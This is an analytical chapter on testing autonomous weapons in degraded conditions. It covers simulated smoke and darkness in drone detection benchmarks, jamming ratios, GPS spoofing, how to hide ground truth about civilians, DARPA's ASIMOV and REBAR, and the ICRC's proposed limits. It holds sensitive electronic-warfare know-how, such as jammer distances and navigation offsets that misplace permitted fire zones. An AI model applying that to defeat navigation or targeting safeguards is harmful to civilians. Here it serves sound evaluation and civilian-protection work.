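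In the calculation, smoke reduces the number of pairs the camera can resolve. A camera needs more contrast to separate fine bars than coarse ones, so as smoke lowers the contrast, the finest bars merge first. If smoke halves the number of pairs resolved at 100 metres, the supervisor performs no better there than at 200 metres in clear air.

The results depend heavily on the number of pairs assumed to give a 50 per cent chance of success. NATO's standard uses 3 pairs for recognition instead of 4, which raises the predicted chance of recognition at 200 metres from 50 to 74 per cent with the same camera. Sjaardema and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the number needed for detection rose from 0.5 in a plain scene to 2.5 in a cluttered one. A street full of rubble, laundry and broken window frames is closer to the cluttered scene. Sjaardema and colleagues conclude that no model predicts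 detection accurately in all bad weather, and that most models ignore differences between observers. Predictions can be too low as well as too high. In 1973, US Navy pilots over the Mediterranean spotted ships at longer ranges than an Air Force laboratory had predicted.

All of this describes people looking at pictures, so it is a reasonable first model of the supervisor. The software that classifies the man at the window may fail at quite different points, and testing it on degraded images is the only way to find them.

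### Altering the picture or modelling the scene

Engineers can produce degraded images in two ways. One is to take a clear photograph and add the fog afterwards. For each pixel, they calculate:

*I = J·t + A·(1 − t)*

*J* is the pixel's original brightness, *t* is the transmittance over the distance to whatever the pixel shows, and *A* is the brightness of the fog. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, a dark coat has a brightness of 0.1, a wall 0.6 and the fog 0.8. With a transmittance of 14 per cent, the coat becomes 0.70 and the wall 0.77. Both are now pale grey, and the difference between them has fallen from 0.5 to 0.07.

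The calculation requires the distance to every pixel, which an ordinary photograph doesn't record. In *Vision-Based Perception of UAV Targets Under Synthetic Fog*, Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026) used a program that estimates which parts of a picture are nearer or farther, but not their distances in metres. They chose five fog strengths by eye and warn that these are relative levels that do not correspond to measured fog. A tester could use such images to find out whether one detector works better than another in fog, but not to claim that a detector is safe down to 80 metres' visibility.

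Darkness and rain need more than this equation. *FlyAwareV2* (2025), a collection of drone images, adds weather to clear pictures because flying in heavy rain or dense fog proved impractical. To make night scenes realistic, it darkens the sky and adds lit street lamps, headlights and windows. *SWUAV-DANet*, a study of detection in severe weather, adds terms for rain streaks, snow and glare to the fog equation.

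The other way is to render the whole scene in a simulator. *SimD3* (2026) describes a simulator in which engineers can adjust fog and snow without moving any objects, so testers get the fixed baseline and single changed condition they want. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) pairs each bad-weather image with one of the same scene in clear weather. Snow raised the share of missed targets by 15.8 percentage points and fog by 12.7, while false alarms hardly changed. The targets were drones, as they were for Pouladi and colleagues.

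An altered photograph shows real buildings and faces, but only from the position where it was taken. Altered video may be enough to test whether a system holds fire and alerts its supervisor. But if the system is expected to back away or drive round to a clearer view, what it sees next depends on how it has just moved, so the test needs a modelled scene or a real street. Everything in a modelled scene, including the people, is artificial.

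### How far detection from drones falls

*AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) measures how well three detection programs find people in aerial photographs. Vinaykumar and Kamasani list a high school as their affiliation. They have released their code and all their results, so anyone with a modest graphics card can repeat the work.

The study used two sets of search-and-rescue pictures. HERIDAL has 101 test photographs of wilderness from high altitude, showing 337 people, and SARD has 862 frames from lower altitude, showing 1,097 people. The study altered each picture in nine ways at three strengths. With the clear originals, that makes 28 conditions per set, or 168 combinations across the two sets and three programs. The study set each program's confidence threshold once, on clear pictures, and kept it fixed because a crew in the air could not retune the software for each patch of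 smoke. The table gives the share of people found at the strongest settings, as a range across the three programs.

| Condition | Setting | People found, HERIDAL | People found, SARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Original picture | 74–79% | 88–89% |
| Smoke | 25% average transmittance | 15–41% | 30–39% |
| Dust | 24% average transmittance | 7–10% | 5–16% |
| Rain | 800 streaks per million pixels | 0.3–6% | 78–86% |
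| Low light | 4.5% of the original light | 0% | 0% |

Smoke and dust let through almost the same amount of light, yet one program found 39 per cent of the people in SARD through smoke and 6 per cent through dust. The simulated dust is brown and grainy, and its patchiness differs from that of the smoke. Vinaykumar and Kamasani have not established which of these differences reduces detection. A test condition should therefore specify what is in the air as well as the extinction coefficient.

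The figures for rain could mislead because the length of the simulated streaks depends on the size of the picture. HERIDAL's pictures are much larger, but most people in both sets take up a similar number of pixels, so the streaks in HERIDAL are several times longer relative to a person. The figures are therefore not good evidence that rain affects high-flying drones much more than low ones. With a different rain model and a different kind of drone picture, *SFQMamba* reports a milder decline. The detector's average precision, a score that counts both misses and false alarms, fell from 0.248 in clear air to 0.171 in heavy rain.

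All three programs failed in low light. The darkest synthetic setting corresponds to dusk, not full darkness, and the model adds electronic noise as it removes light, so the study cannot separate their effects. As a check, Vinaykumar and Kamasani ran one program on 300 real night pictures, and it found 2 of 759 people. Those pictures show city streets, which the program had never been trained on, so darkness may account for only part of the failure. Retraining on moderately dark pictures raised the detection rate at the darkest synthetic setting from zero to between 6 and 19 per cent. On the real night pictures, the retrained program found 4 people instead of 2.

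When a program detected someone, it usually drew the box in the right place. It typically failed by detecting nobody, which looks the same to a supervisor as an empty street, and the people it missed may be civilians. The weapon in the smoke variants is supposed to warn its supervisor when it can no longer identify the target. It cannot base that warning on its own detections, so it needs a separate measurement of the light or the smoke. Vinaykumar and Kamasani recommend measuring the ambient light on the aircraft, which is cheap.

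A system that works from video may lose less performance than the table suggests. The programs in *AegisBench* processed one still image at a time. In *Evaluation of Spatio-Temporal Small Object Detection in Real-World Adverse Weather Conditions*, van Lier and van Leeuwen (2025) filmed small objects in real wind, rain and haze, and found that a detector that compares several successive frames held up well. Testers should find out whether their system uses video or single images before applying published percentages to it.

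### The ratio of jamming to signal

A radio receiver fails when unwanted power on its frequency drowns the signal it is trying to hear. The textbook measure is the ratio of jamming power to signal power at the receiver, written J/S. In free space, radio energy spreads out over an ever larger sphere, so the power that arrives falls with the square of the distance:

*J/S = (P_J / P_S) × (d_S / d_J)²*

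*P_J* and *P_S* are the effective powers of the jammer and the friendly transmitter, meaning the power each sends towards the receiver after its antenna focuses the signal. *d_J* and *d_S* are their distances from the receiver. The formula assumes that nothing obstructs either signal, that both transmit within the receiver's band, and that the receiver's antenna is equally sensitive towards the jammer and the transmitter.

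Suppose the effective powers are equal, the friendly transmitter is 10 km from the receiver and the jammer is 1 km from it. The jamming-to-signal ratio is (10/1)², or 100. Engineers usually state it in decibels, ten times its base-10 logarithm, so a ratio of 100 is 20 decibels.

To set the conditions, the team also needs to know how much jamming the receiver can tolerate. It can measure this on a bench by raising the jamming-to-signal ratio until messages stop getting through. If the limit is 10 decibels and the friendly transmitter is still at 10 km, a jammer also at 10 km gives a ratio of 0 decibels, and the link works. With the jammer at 3.2 km the ratio reaches the limit, and at 1 km it is ten times the limit. The favourable condition could then be no jammer, or one at 10 km or more. The adverse condition could be a jammer at 1 km, if an enemy could get that close according to the threat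 assessment. Runs with the jammer at around 3 km would show how the system behaves when the link is close to failing.

In the street example, the adverse condition in the rewritten table puts a jammer 400 metres from the vehicle but omits the supervisor's position, which the formula needs. If the powers are equal and the supervisor is 200 metres from the vehicle, the jamming-to-signal ratio is minus 6 decibels and the jamming does nothing. At 4 km, the ratio is 20 decibels. The baseline therefore has to specify the supervisor's position.

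As with smoke, the condition should describe the cause, here the jammer and the positions of the jammer, supervisor and system. The jamming-to-signal ratio depends partly on the system's own radio, so testers should record it as a result. In a real street they will have to measure it, because concrete walls may block the jammer's signal, the supervisor's or both.

### Links that come and go

In the uncertain condition, the jammer switches on and off at irregular intervals. The simplest model has two states, link good and link bad, with a fixed chance per second of switching from each to the other. If the link leaves the good state at rate *a* and the bad state at rate *b*, the average outage lasts 1/*b* seconds and the link is bad for a fraction *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the time.

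Suppose two links are each down for 20 per cent of the time. Outages average half a second on the first link, with two seconds of service between them, and 30 seconds on the second, with two minutes of service between them. The expected behaviour requires the weapon's alert to reach the supervisor within five seconds. If the weapon keeps resending until the link returns, the alert arrives late about once in 100,000 attempts on the first link and 17 per cent of the time on the second.

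Short outages are worse for other tasks. Suppose the supervisor needs ten unbroken seconds of video to tell a rifle from a broom. If the link is good at the start, the chance of getting ten unbroken seconds is less than 1 per cent on the first link and 92 per cent on the second. A report that the system "tolerates 20 per cent loss of communications" would be true or false depending on the timing of the outages and the task, so testers should choose the switching rates deliberately and run both short and long outages.

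The model starts and stops outages at random, but an enemy may time them deliberately. The worst moment for an outage in the street is just as the smoke thins and a resident appears where the gunman had been. Random outages will seldom fall at that moment, so testers can script that run separately. For the random runs, they should save the sequence of outages and replay it so that two versions of the software face the same interruptions.

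### No position and a false position

Satellite navigation can fail in two ways that call for different tests. When jamming overpowers the satellites' signals, which are very weak by the time they reach the ground, the receiver stops giving a position. The system can notice this at once and fall back on cameras, wheel counters or motion sensors. When the receiver picks up a false signal, it continues to report a position, but a wrong one, with no sign of trouble.

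To simulate a loss of satellite navigation, engineers cut off the satellite position at a chosen moment and let the backup's error grow. Motion sensors estimate position by adding up accelerations, so a small constant error in measured acceleration causes a position error that grows with the square of time. An acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the position estimate off by 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 km after ten. The test condition should therefore state how long the outage lasts, since losing satellite navigation for thirty seconds is a different test from losing it for ten minutes.

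To simulate deception, testers leave the navigation receiver running and add an offset to its output. Suppose the weapon may fire only at the three façades, and it calculates a window's location from its own position. If that position is wrong by 30 metres, a window in the building next door may appear to lie inside the permitted area. The weapon could then fire at that window even though its software is applying the geographical limit as designed.

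A weapon that loses navigation should alert its supervisor, and once its estimated position error grows too large, it should give up any authority to fire that depends on location. If it is receiving false signals, it first has to detect that something is wrong, for instance because its satellite position is 30 metres from the one calculated from its wheels and cameras. Testers should score how long that takes and what the weapon does in the meantime. They should try a gradual offset as well as a sudden one, since a check that catches a jump may miss a slow drift. They also need an independent record of the vehicle's true position, because its own log will contain the false one.

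### Jamming on a real range

The most direct test is to transmit real interference at a real system, but this is hard to arrange in the United States. The defence news site C4ISRNET reported that the Pentagon, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Federal Communications Commission each have rules on tests that interfere with GPS or communications, and that organisers need approval before they transmit. The interference spreads beyond the test range and can disrupt navigation in nearby towns and on commercial aircraft. Many military ranges have no jamming equipment, and the best-equipped, such as White Sands in New Mexico, are in heavy demand from larger programmes.

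The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, ran into these limits when it looked for a place to test cheap long-range attack drones under jamming. Trent Emeneker, who leads several of its autonomy projects, began scouting in the summer of 2024 with Ukraine at the top of his list. "There's no better place in the world to test," he told reporters. But political approval became increasingly unlikely, and other countries had restrictions much like America's. The unit settled on a remote range in Alaska and held a four-day trial there in late June 2025.

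In a trial of US drones in Alaska, the Army's 11th Airborne Division supplied the jamming. Much of its equipment was more than 20 years old and built for Iraq and Afghanistan, and on the first day it had less effect than the organisers wanted. The equipment was poorly suited to disrupting the drones' control links, so the trial shifted towards jamming satellite navigation. According to Defense News' *Jammed and confused Alaska trial shows pitfalls of fielding US drones* (2025), neither of the two attack drones performed well under electronic warfare. One repeatedly failed to find its target when jammed, and crashed into a hill. The other flew past its target, hit the ground and burned. By the end, both had made impacts and were getting closer to their targets.

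Emeneker said it was too early to tell how much of this came from jamming and how much from software bugs. The trial's format may have been sensible for improving a prototype in four days, but it was poorly suited to measuring performance and would have made the two causes hard to separate. The companies flew baseline flights on the first day, which were the right comparison to include. But the organisers also wanted them to fix problems overnight and return with something better, while the Army's operators were learning to jam more effectively. Because the drones varied as well as the kind and strength of the jamming, no two flights differed only in the jamming.

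The accounts of the trial describe no attempt to feed the drones false positions and no deliberate change in weather or light; the range had nearly 21 hours of daylight. The jammers were also old, so even if the drones had passed, the trial would have shown little about how they would fare against modern equipment that shifts frequency. *11th Airborne Division Conducts Groundbreaking UAS Experimentation in Alaska* (Roth, 2025) reports that the same division held another electronic warfare event with drone makers in Alaska later that year.

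### Injecting signals instead

Testers who cannot transmit interference over the air can feed it directly into the receiver. They replace the receiver's antenna with a cable from a signal generator, which reproduces the satellite signals for a chosen place and time. They can then add interference at any interference-to-signal ratio, or change the simulated signals to indicate a false position. The receiver is real and responds as it would outdoors, and with proper shielding almost no signal escapes the room. Testers can also repeat a run exactly, which the crew in Alaska could not do.

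Because the cable bypasses the antenna, the test leaves out the effects of the vehicle's own body and electronics, and of any antenna design that rejects interference from one direction. If the complete system fits in a room lined with radio-absorbing material, testers can broadcast to it there. For a moving vehicle, they can instead have the software discard the satellite position while a safety operator still sees it. This tests the backup navigation on a real road or in flight, but not how the receiver behaves under attack.

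"GPS-denied" in a press release could refer to any of these arrangements. In October 2026 the US Navy announced that a drone had flown mission tasks and landed on moving ships without GPS or a pilot (Seapower Magazine, *Navy Flies Drones Without GPS, Lands Autonomously on Moving Ships*, 2026). The drone uses a camera to recognise the ship's shape and software to predict the deck's rise and fall. Engineers tested the software indoors over a scale model of a patrol craft before flying it at sea.

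The trial removed satellite navigation and used a physically moving deck. The Navy did not disclose the number of landings, the sea state, the visibility, or whether GPS was jammed or the GPS position was simply withheld. The announcement therefore supports the claim that the drone can land without GPS, but gives no information on how often it succeeds or in what weather.

Without GPS, the drone depends on its camera to navigate, so fog over the deck now impairs its navigation as well as its ability to see targets. One response is to add a backup that does not rely on vision. D'Urso (2026), in *Northrop Grumman and SandboxAQ Explain How Lumberjack Is Preparing for GPS-Denied Operations*, reports the two companies' account of a summer 2026 flight in which an attack drone combined visual navigation with a sensor that reads the Earth's magnetic field. The obvious next variant for the Navy's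 system is to keep the same ship and landing, still without GPS, and reduce visibility in measured steps.

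## Representing what is not known, above all whether civilians are present

An uncertain condition tests how the weapon and its supervisor act when information is missing, so a milder version of the adverse condition can't replace it. In the rewritten conditions for the street, the buildings have no residents in the favourable setting and twelve in the adverse one. A halfway setting with six residents visible to the cameras would let the weapon and its supervisor respond to civilians known to be present. It wouldn't test how they act when nobody knows whether the middle floors are empty or full. For the same reason, steady smoke of medium thickness is no substitute for gusts.

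### Three meanings of "uncertain"

The uncertain entries for Land-101, the scenario with the three apartment buildings, cover three different situations.

Four of the seven entries concern a *fixed fact that Alpha cannot confirm*: who is on the middle floors, whether Beta has built barricades, which passages link the buildings, and how many people are next door. The entry on intelligence concerns *conflicting reports* about which building contains the command post. The wind and the intermittent jamming are *conditions that may change* during the mission. The entry on civilians also belongs partly in this last group, because it covers their irregular movement as well as their unknown number, so testers should split it into two variables.

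In the convoy scenario, a lorry's emissions suggest a military cargo but don't prove it, sensors and human informants give different vehicle counts, and nobody knows exactly when the convoy will reach the bridge.

When a fact is unconfirmed, the tester decides what is true before the run and keeps it true throughout. The runs should come in pairs that start the system with exactly the same evidence, one with residents on the middle floors and one without. The consequences differ between the two runs, but the expected behaviour is the same because neither the weapon nor its supervisor can tell the runs apart.

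A scenario with conflicting reports needs a defined true situation and at least two reports about it. If video places the command post in the middle building and radio intercepts place it in the northern one, it should be in the middle building in some runs, the northern one in others, and occasionally in the southern one, so that both reports are wrong. If the video were always right, software that ignored the intercepts would get a perfect score. Testers should also include reports that agree only because they share a source, such as those from two analysts who watched the same drone footage, because these don't provide the independent confirmation that the firing rule may require.

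When future conditions may vary, the tester writes a rule for how they change. The wind might shift at random intervals, with a distribution taken from weather records, or at one scripted moment. The system should not lose marks for failing to predict the shift. The tester specifies what the system should do once the shift happens, including after the supervisor has approved a shot.

### Hiding the ground truth

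Simulation makes it fairly easy to represent what is not known, because the tester can separately set what is true, control what evidence reaches the system, and record what the system concludes.

*REBAR*, a test framework for autonomous systems, as described by Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026), lets engineers replace a drone's image recognition with a perfect list of the objects in view or a deliberately degraded one. Suppose the weapon in the street fires at a resident. If it still fires when the list correctly labels her as a civilian, the fault lies in its rules for firing. If it fires only when it uses its own image recognition, the fault probably lies in that software.

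A simulator can leak to the system whether civilians are present. It may pass the system a list of every object in the building, including people behind walls. It may also run slightly slower when it has twelve more people to draw, and learning software can detect the delay. Paired runs, with and without residents but with evidence meant to be identical, help to catch such leaks. If the system behaves differently when residents are present, either it has received information it should not have or its behaviour varies at random. Repeating each run will distinguish between these explanations.

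Supervisors pick up clues too. If every run labelled "uncertain" turns out to have residents in it, they will learn to hold fire whenever they see the label. The tester should choose at random whether residents are present, and neither the supervisor nor the person who briefs them should know beforehand.

### "None detected" and "none present"

Suppose, for illustration, that civilians are in the building in 20 per cent of cases. The sensor detects them 90 per cent of the time when they are there, and it never gives a false detection. If the sensor detects no civilians, the probability that none are in the building is about 98 per cent.

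Civilians are present in 200 of 1,000 cases. The sensor finds them in 180 and misses them in 20. It also correctly reports no civilians in the other 800. So it reports no civilians 820 times, and civilians are present in 20 of those cases, or about 2.4 per cent.

If smoke cuts the detection rate to 50 per cent, the sensor reports nobody 900 times, and civilians are present in 100 of those cases. The chance that civilians are present after a report of nobody is therefore about 11 per cent. This is more than four times the risk without smoke, although the supervisor's screen looks the same.

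In general, if civilians are present with probability *p* and the sensor finds them with probability *d*, the chance that they are present after no detection is:

*p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]*

How much a second look helps depends on whether the two looks fail independently. If they do, the chance of missing civilians in smoke twice is 25 per cent, and the risk that civilians are present after two reports of nobody falls to about 6 per cent. If the same patch of smoke blocks both looks, the second adds nothing and the risk stays at 11 per cent. Testers can find out which case is closer to the truth by recording whether misses come in runs.

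Walls can hide people from a camera, as smoke can. Suppose that in half of the occupied cases everyone is in rooms without windows. A camera that detects people in 90 per cent of the other occupied cases then detects them in only 45 per cent of all occupied cases, so the risk that people are present after no detection is 12 per cent even in clear air. A commander can learn little about the chance of detecting people in a stairwell from a detection rate measured on people standing in the open.

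The number of residents also affects how hard the test is. If the camera has a 50 per cent chance of seeing each resident, independently, it will miss all twelve about once in 4,000 attempts, but it will miss a single resident half the time. The rewritten condition, "none or twelve", may therefore be too easy, and testers should add runs with one or two residents.

A sensor can miss civilians who are inside a building, so "none detected" does not mean "none present". Software that stores both as "civilians: 0" loses that distinction. A better record would state what the sensor searched, when, and how likely it was to detect anyone who was there.

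### Unknowns with odds and unknowns without

The 20 per cent in the illustration is invented, and nobody would know the figure for a real street. Testers can measure the odds of some unknowns, such as how often gusts hide a window or a radio link drops. But nobody is likely to have counted how often families stay in a building after a command post moves in.

Engineers separate these two kinds of unknown with two nested loops. In the *outer loop*, they choose a set of assumptions to which they cannot assign odds, such as how often residents have stayed. In the *inner loop*, they hold those assumptions fixed and run the simulation many times while gusts, outages and missed detections vary at random. These runs give a percentage for that set of assumptions. The engineers then change the assumptions and repeat the runs.

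For the detection example, the inner loop would produce roughly the figures below. These are simple enough to calculate directly, but the results of simulating the whole street would not be.

| Assumed share of cases with civilians | Chance that civilians are present after no detection, clear air | The same, in smoke |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 11% |
| 50% | 9% | 33% |

The result for smoke is between 3 and 33 per cent, depending on how often residents have stayed. Averaging the three rows would give 16 per cent, which looks more precise but assumes that the rows are equally likely. More runs of the inner loop would make each figure more exact, but only better information about the street, such as a patrol's report, can narrow the range.

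The range also covers only the assumptions that the team tried. Somebody has to justify the choice of 5 and 50 per cent, as well as the choice of the thickest smoke.

Sometimes the range of estimates for the probability that civilians are present doesn't affect the decision. If everyone agrees that the weapon should hold fire whether the probability is 3 per cent or 33, the team can stop arguing about the figure. If they would allow it to fire at 3 per cent but not at 33, it is worth sending a patrol to find out whether civilians are there.

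### Modelling the people in the street

A simulation's designers have to specify how many civilians there are, where they go, what they do when shooting starts, and how easily a sensor could misidentify them as fighters.

*Density* is the easiest to obtain but also the easiest to misuse. Public data sets such as LandScan and WorldPop estimate the number of people in each cell of a world grid. LandScan's global cells are about a kilometre across, and its figures are averages over the whole day. That may be enough to compare two districts, but a tester cannot use it to work out who is on the third floor at noon. Censuses and grids also count people who have since fled. In the partly evacuated district of Land-101, the team would have to multiply the old figure by a guess at the share of people who remain, and that guess belongs in the outer loop.

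Modellers usually simulate *daily movement* by giving each person a home, some errands and a timetable. Phone records can supply these patterns in peacetime, but in a besieged district people may go out only to fetch water. The rate of movement determines how long a check of the street stays valid. If residents enter an empty street at random, on average once every 30 minutes, the chance that at least one enters is 6 per cent in the first two minutes and 74 per cent in the first 40. The 40-minute time limit suggested earlier for the weapon would therefore be far too long if the weapon relied on a single check at the start.

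*Flight* from fighting is harder to model. People run from what they believe is dangerous, and they may be wrong. Under NATO's framework for protecting civilians, planners should study what the population itself perceives as threats, according to a report on a tabletop exercise by the Dutch peace organisation PAX (2022). A resident who thinks the shots are coming from the north will run south, possibly straight towards the weapon. The weapon's first shot may also bring people out of doorways, so that more of them are in the street when it fires again. Simulated residents therefore have to react to what the weapon does rather than follow a fixed script.

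The last problem is the resemblance between protected people and lawful targets. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), offers several examples that would make good test cases. In one, a soldier lays down a weapon and raises his hands while another prepares to shoulder one, and the two movements can look much the same to a sensor. In another, enemy soldiers use utility trucks of the same shape as those in which families are fleeing. In a third, a civilian steals weapons from a base, and whether he loses his protection depends on whether he wants to sell them or to help the enemy. A camera can't determine his motive, so the expected behaviour can't depend on the weapon judging it correctly.

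Surrender is hard to script because the law does not prescribe a single way to do it. Some states treat a white flag as surrender, while others treat it only as a request to talk. A wounded person may lie still or wave their arms in pain. Testers should therefore include several forms of surrender and injury.

#### Dummies, actors and simulated people

On a range, testers can stand dummies in windows to represent civilians. A dummy is cheap, stays where the tester puts it and can survive being shot at. But it needs heating to resemble a person on a thermal camera, and even a dummy on rails doesn't flinch, hide behind a door or come out to look for a child. Software may also learn to recognise the dummies.

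Actors can do all of those things, but they can take part only when the weapon cannot fire. Testers therefore replace the gun with a camera or a harmless laser and record when the software would have fired. Actors also make it harder to keep the ground truth hidden, because the safety officer must know where every person is. That officer should have a separate radio channel and no contact with the supervisor.

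A third possibility is live, virtual and constructive testing, which inserts simulated residents into a real vehicle's sensor feed. This is safe, and testers can repeat it exactly, but the inserted figures must fade into the real smoke as a person would. The test is too easy if they stay crisp while the wall behind them turns grey.

#### What commanders ask about civilians

*Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in a Large-Scale Contingency Operation Wargame* (Lewis, Olson and colleagues, 2026) describes a wargame that shows what people want to know about civilians before they decide. In February 2025 the analysis organisation CNA gathered 25 participants in Honolulu, most from US military commands, to play six fictional situations in a large Pacific war. At each step, from the commander's first statement of intent to the assessment after the strike, players had to name the information they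 needed, the decision it would support, and where they could get it.

A test team could ask its supervisors the same questions and use the answers to decide what evidence to include in each variant. The public summary does not list the players' answers; the detailed findings were to go into a classified report. According to the summary, players became more interested in information about civilians as they saw how useful it was, and increasingly regarded protecting civilians as a military advantage. These opinions come from one event, which was held to explore that approach. Lewis and colleagues call it the first analytic wargame on the subject, which suggests that little such work has been done.

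Researchers have also begun to run such studies with language models instead of people. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) uses simulated conflicts to test whether models follow the law on targeting and how much civilian harm they tolerate. These tests are more relevant to software that advises a commander than to a weapon's ability to tell whether a room is empty.

### DARPA's attempt to measure ethical difficulty

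The largest public effort to build scenarios of this kind is ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values). It is run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for speculative research. The programme aims to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready a given system is to act in it. It does not build weapons or software to control them.

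DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts, each exploring a different approach. The recipients include Lockheed Martin, the software company Kitware and the University of New South Wales. Several of them are developing simulators that can generate many versions of a scenario at increasing levels of difficulty. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don’t know if what we’re trying to do is even possible."

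*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a DARPA-funded paper by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, including two at Lockheed Martin, proposes simulating many variants of a mission. An armed drone is allowed to attack enemy convoys inside marked zones. It finds a convoy, but there is a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The team would score the drone's design and the difficulty of the situation beforehand, and the drone's behaviour during each run.

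The resulting grade starts with a number, where 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers mean improvements on that minimum. Letters can follow the number to mark conduct beyond what the law requires, such as accepting a disadvantage to reduce civilian casualties. The paper presents the method but no test results. It describes the apartment building as "potentially heavily populated", which leaves open the central fact of whether civilians are inside, so a team that ran this scenario would need to fill the building in some runs and empty it in others.

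*REBAR* does have results, and it very probably grew out of ASIMOV, although the paper does not name the programme. DARPA funded the work, and the contributors include staff of Kitware and of Duality Robotics, whose simulator *REBAR* uses. Duality had announced a partnership with Kitware on ASIMOV in a press release (Duality AI, 2025).

Diller and colleagues tested a simulated drone that searches an area for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, and marks what it finds as a target. They ran 215 set-ups that varied the drone's direction of approach, the amount of concealment, and the density and proximity of civilians. The drone was good at recognising vehicles, enemy personnel and bystanders, and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets close to bystanders, even in easy set-ups. Diller and colleagues conclude that it should not go anywhere civilians are likely to be.

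The drone could evidently recognise bystanders but marked targets near them anyway, so a better camera would not have helped. The paper's conditions for marking a target concern how confident and consistent the identification is, not whether bystanders are nearby, so the failure may simply reflect a missing rule. Even so, this kind of failure would not have shown up in a count of completed missions.

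Every listed set-up includes civilians, so the study shows how the drone behaves when they are nearby, but not how it behaves when it cannot determine whether they are present.

*REBAR* rates the difficulty of each factor in a run, such as rain, fog and altitude, from 0 to 100, and gives the whole run the lowest of these ratings so that a pass never earns more credit than the easiest factor justifies. Even a run in the thickest fog gets a low rating if it is not raining. When the system fails an item, that item drops out of the score and lowers a separate confidence figure. Quoting the score without the confidence figure could therefore make a worse performance look better. In one worked example, failing an easy item raises the score from 30 to 50 while confidence falls from 100 to 66 per cent.

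The ratings in the published example measure how hard it is to spot a vehicle from the air. A soldier surrendering on a clear day would be easy by that standard, though he may be a harder case legally. Users can write other rating tables, but Diller and colleagues acknowledge that this takes a lot of expert work.

### Scoring behaviour under doubt

The presumption of civilian status comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on protecting victims of war. It includes a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as homes and schools. According to the ICRC, the attacker must assess whether the circumstances provide enough indications to justify an attack.

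States disagree about how much doubt triggers the presumption that a person is a civilian. When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I, it declared that the presumption applies only where substantial doubt remains after the available information has been assessed, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. A British and a Swiss test team might therefore specify different expected behaviour for the same blurred figure.

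The presumption covers the man at the window. Any residents behind him are not the proposed target, so they come under the rules on proportionality and precautions, which don't specify how much weight to give a one-in-nine chance that a family is behind the wall. Testers should use separate variables for doubt about the man's status and doubt about who else is present, since a system may handle one well and the other badly.

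The presumption suggests three measures for doubt about the target. They depend on a panel of lawyers and experienced soldiers who grade the evidence in each run beforehand, without knowing the truth.

| | Evidence meets the firing rule | Evidence leaves doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon fires | Correct engagement | Engagement under doubt |
| Weapon holds fire | Needless hold | Correct hold |

In a hypothetical trial, a weapon is tested in 200 doubtful runs and 200 others. It fires in 12 of the doubtful runs, so its rate of engagement under doubt is 6 per cent. It holds fire in 50 of the other runs, so its rate of needless holds is 25 per cent.

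Even if the man was a fighter in nine of the 12 engagements under doubt, all 12 still count as failures, because the expected behaviour depends on the information available to the weapon. The testers should report the three civilian deaths separately.

The manufacturer might respond by raising the confidence the software requires before it fires. That could cut engagements under doubt to 2 per cent but raise needless holds to 45 per cent. The data cannot settle which setting is right, so commanders and lawyers have to choose. They should recognise that the infantry the weapon is covering can die when it holds fire needlessly.

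The ICRC objects to part of this approach because it holds that decisions about a person's status depend on context and cannot be reduced to numerical values in a weapon's target profile. The panel's grades do not resolve that objection, since they show only how the weapon behaves on evidence the panel has seen, and on a real street it will encounter evidence the panel has not seen.

### Should the weapon be there at all?

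The ICRC would keep autonomous weapons out of the apartment-building scenario. It wants a treaty that bans weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand and predict, and weapons that target people. It would allow others only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. A human would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off, and the treaty would limit the area it covers, how long it operates and how many strikes it makes. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Gisel, an ICRC official, stressed in August 2026 that the organisation does not seek to ban all autonomous weapons.

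Land-101 breaks these limits in at least three ways. The targets include people, the buildings are military objectives only because Beta is using them, and residents may be inside or next door.

Unlike a soldier who chooses a target and fires a rifle at it, someone who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where. The ICRC therefore maintains that the user must judge in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active, while allowing for foreseeable changes. It argues that nobody can do this where civilians come and go, because there are too many possibilities. The ICRC adds that the limits it proposes largely match current practice. Most autonomous weapons now defend against missiles or attack radars and ships, in places where civilians are absent or barriers keep them out, and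 a human supervises almost all of them.

Other states prefer to set limits case by case. Recent drafts from the group of government experts, which Persi Paoli and colleagues quote, call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The June 2026 draft made operational context one factor in deciding how much control is needed. In 2023 the United States, Britain, Japan and four other countries proposed similar draft articles. These would ban weapons that cannot comply with the law and leave room to adjust limits on targets, area and duration.

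Their case has some force. The law of war doesn't forbid every attack near civilians, and a flat rule could exclude a weapon that would do less harm than the alternative. If the commander would otherwise shell the apartment buildings, a precise autonomous weapon might save lives. The rule, read literally, might also prevent a city from using an automatic system to shoot down incoming missiles.

In response to the comparison with shelling, the ICRC argues that an attacker usually has more than two options. If another weapon would let a person intervene before the strike, or allow time to warn the residents, the duty to take precautions may require the attacker to use it. An attacker cannot excuse a missing warning by saying that the chosen weapon did not allow for one.

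The disagreement depends partly on how well anyone can predict what civilians will do while the weapon is active. Predictions may be good enough for two minutes on a street that a patrol has just checked, but probably not for forty minutes in a district where people still go out for water. Testers can gather evidence on this by varying both the activation time and the residents across variants.

Such tests would still be needed under the Red Cross rule, because someone has to establish that civilians are absent. A camera detecting nobody is not enough evidence on its own, as the 11 per cent in smoke shows. Fences, patrols or a stretch of open sea would be stronger evidence. The tests would then focus on whether the weapon and its supervisor detect civilians entering the area, and how quickly they stop the attack.

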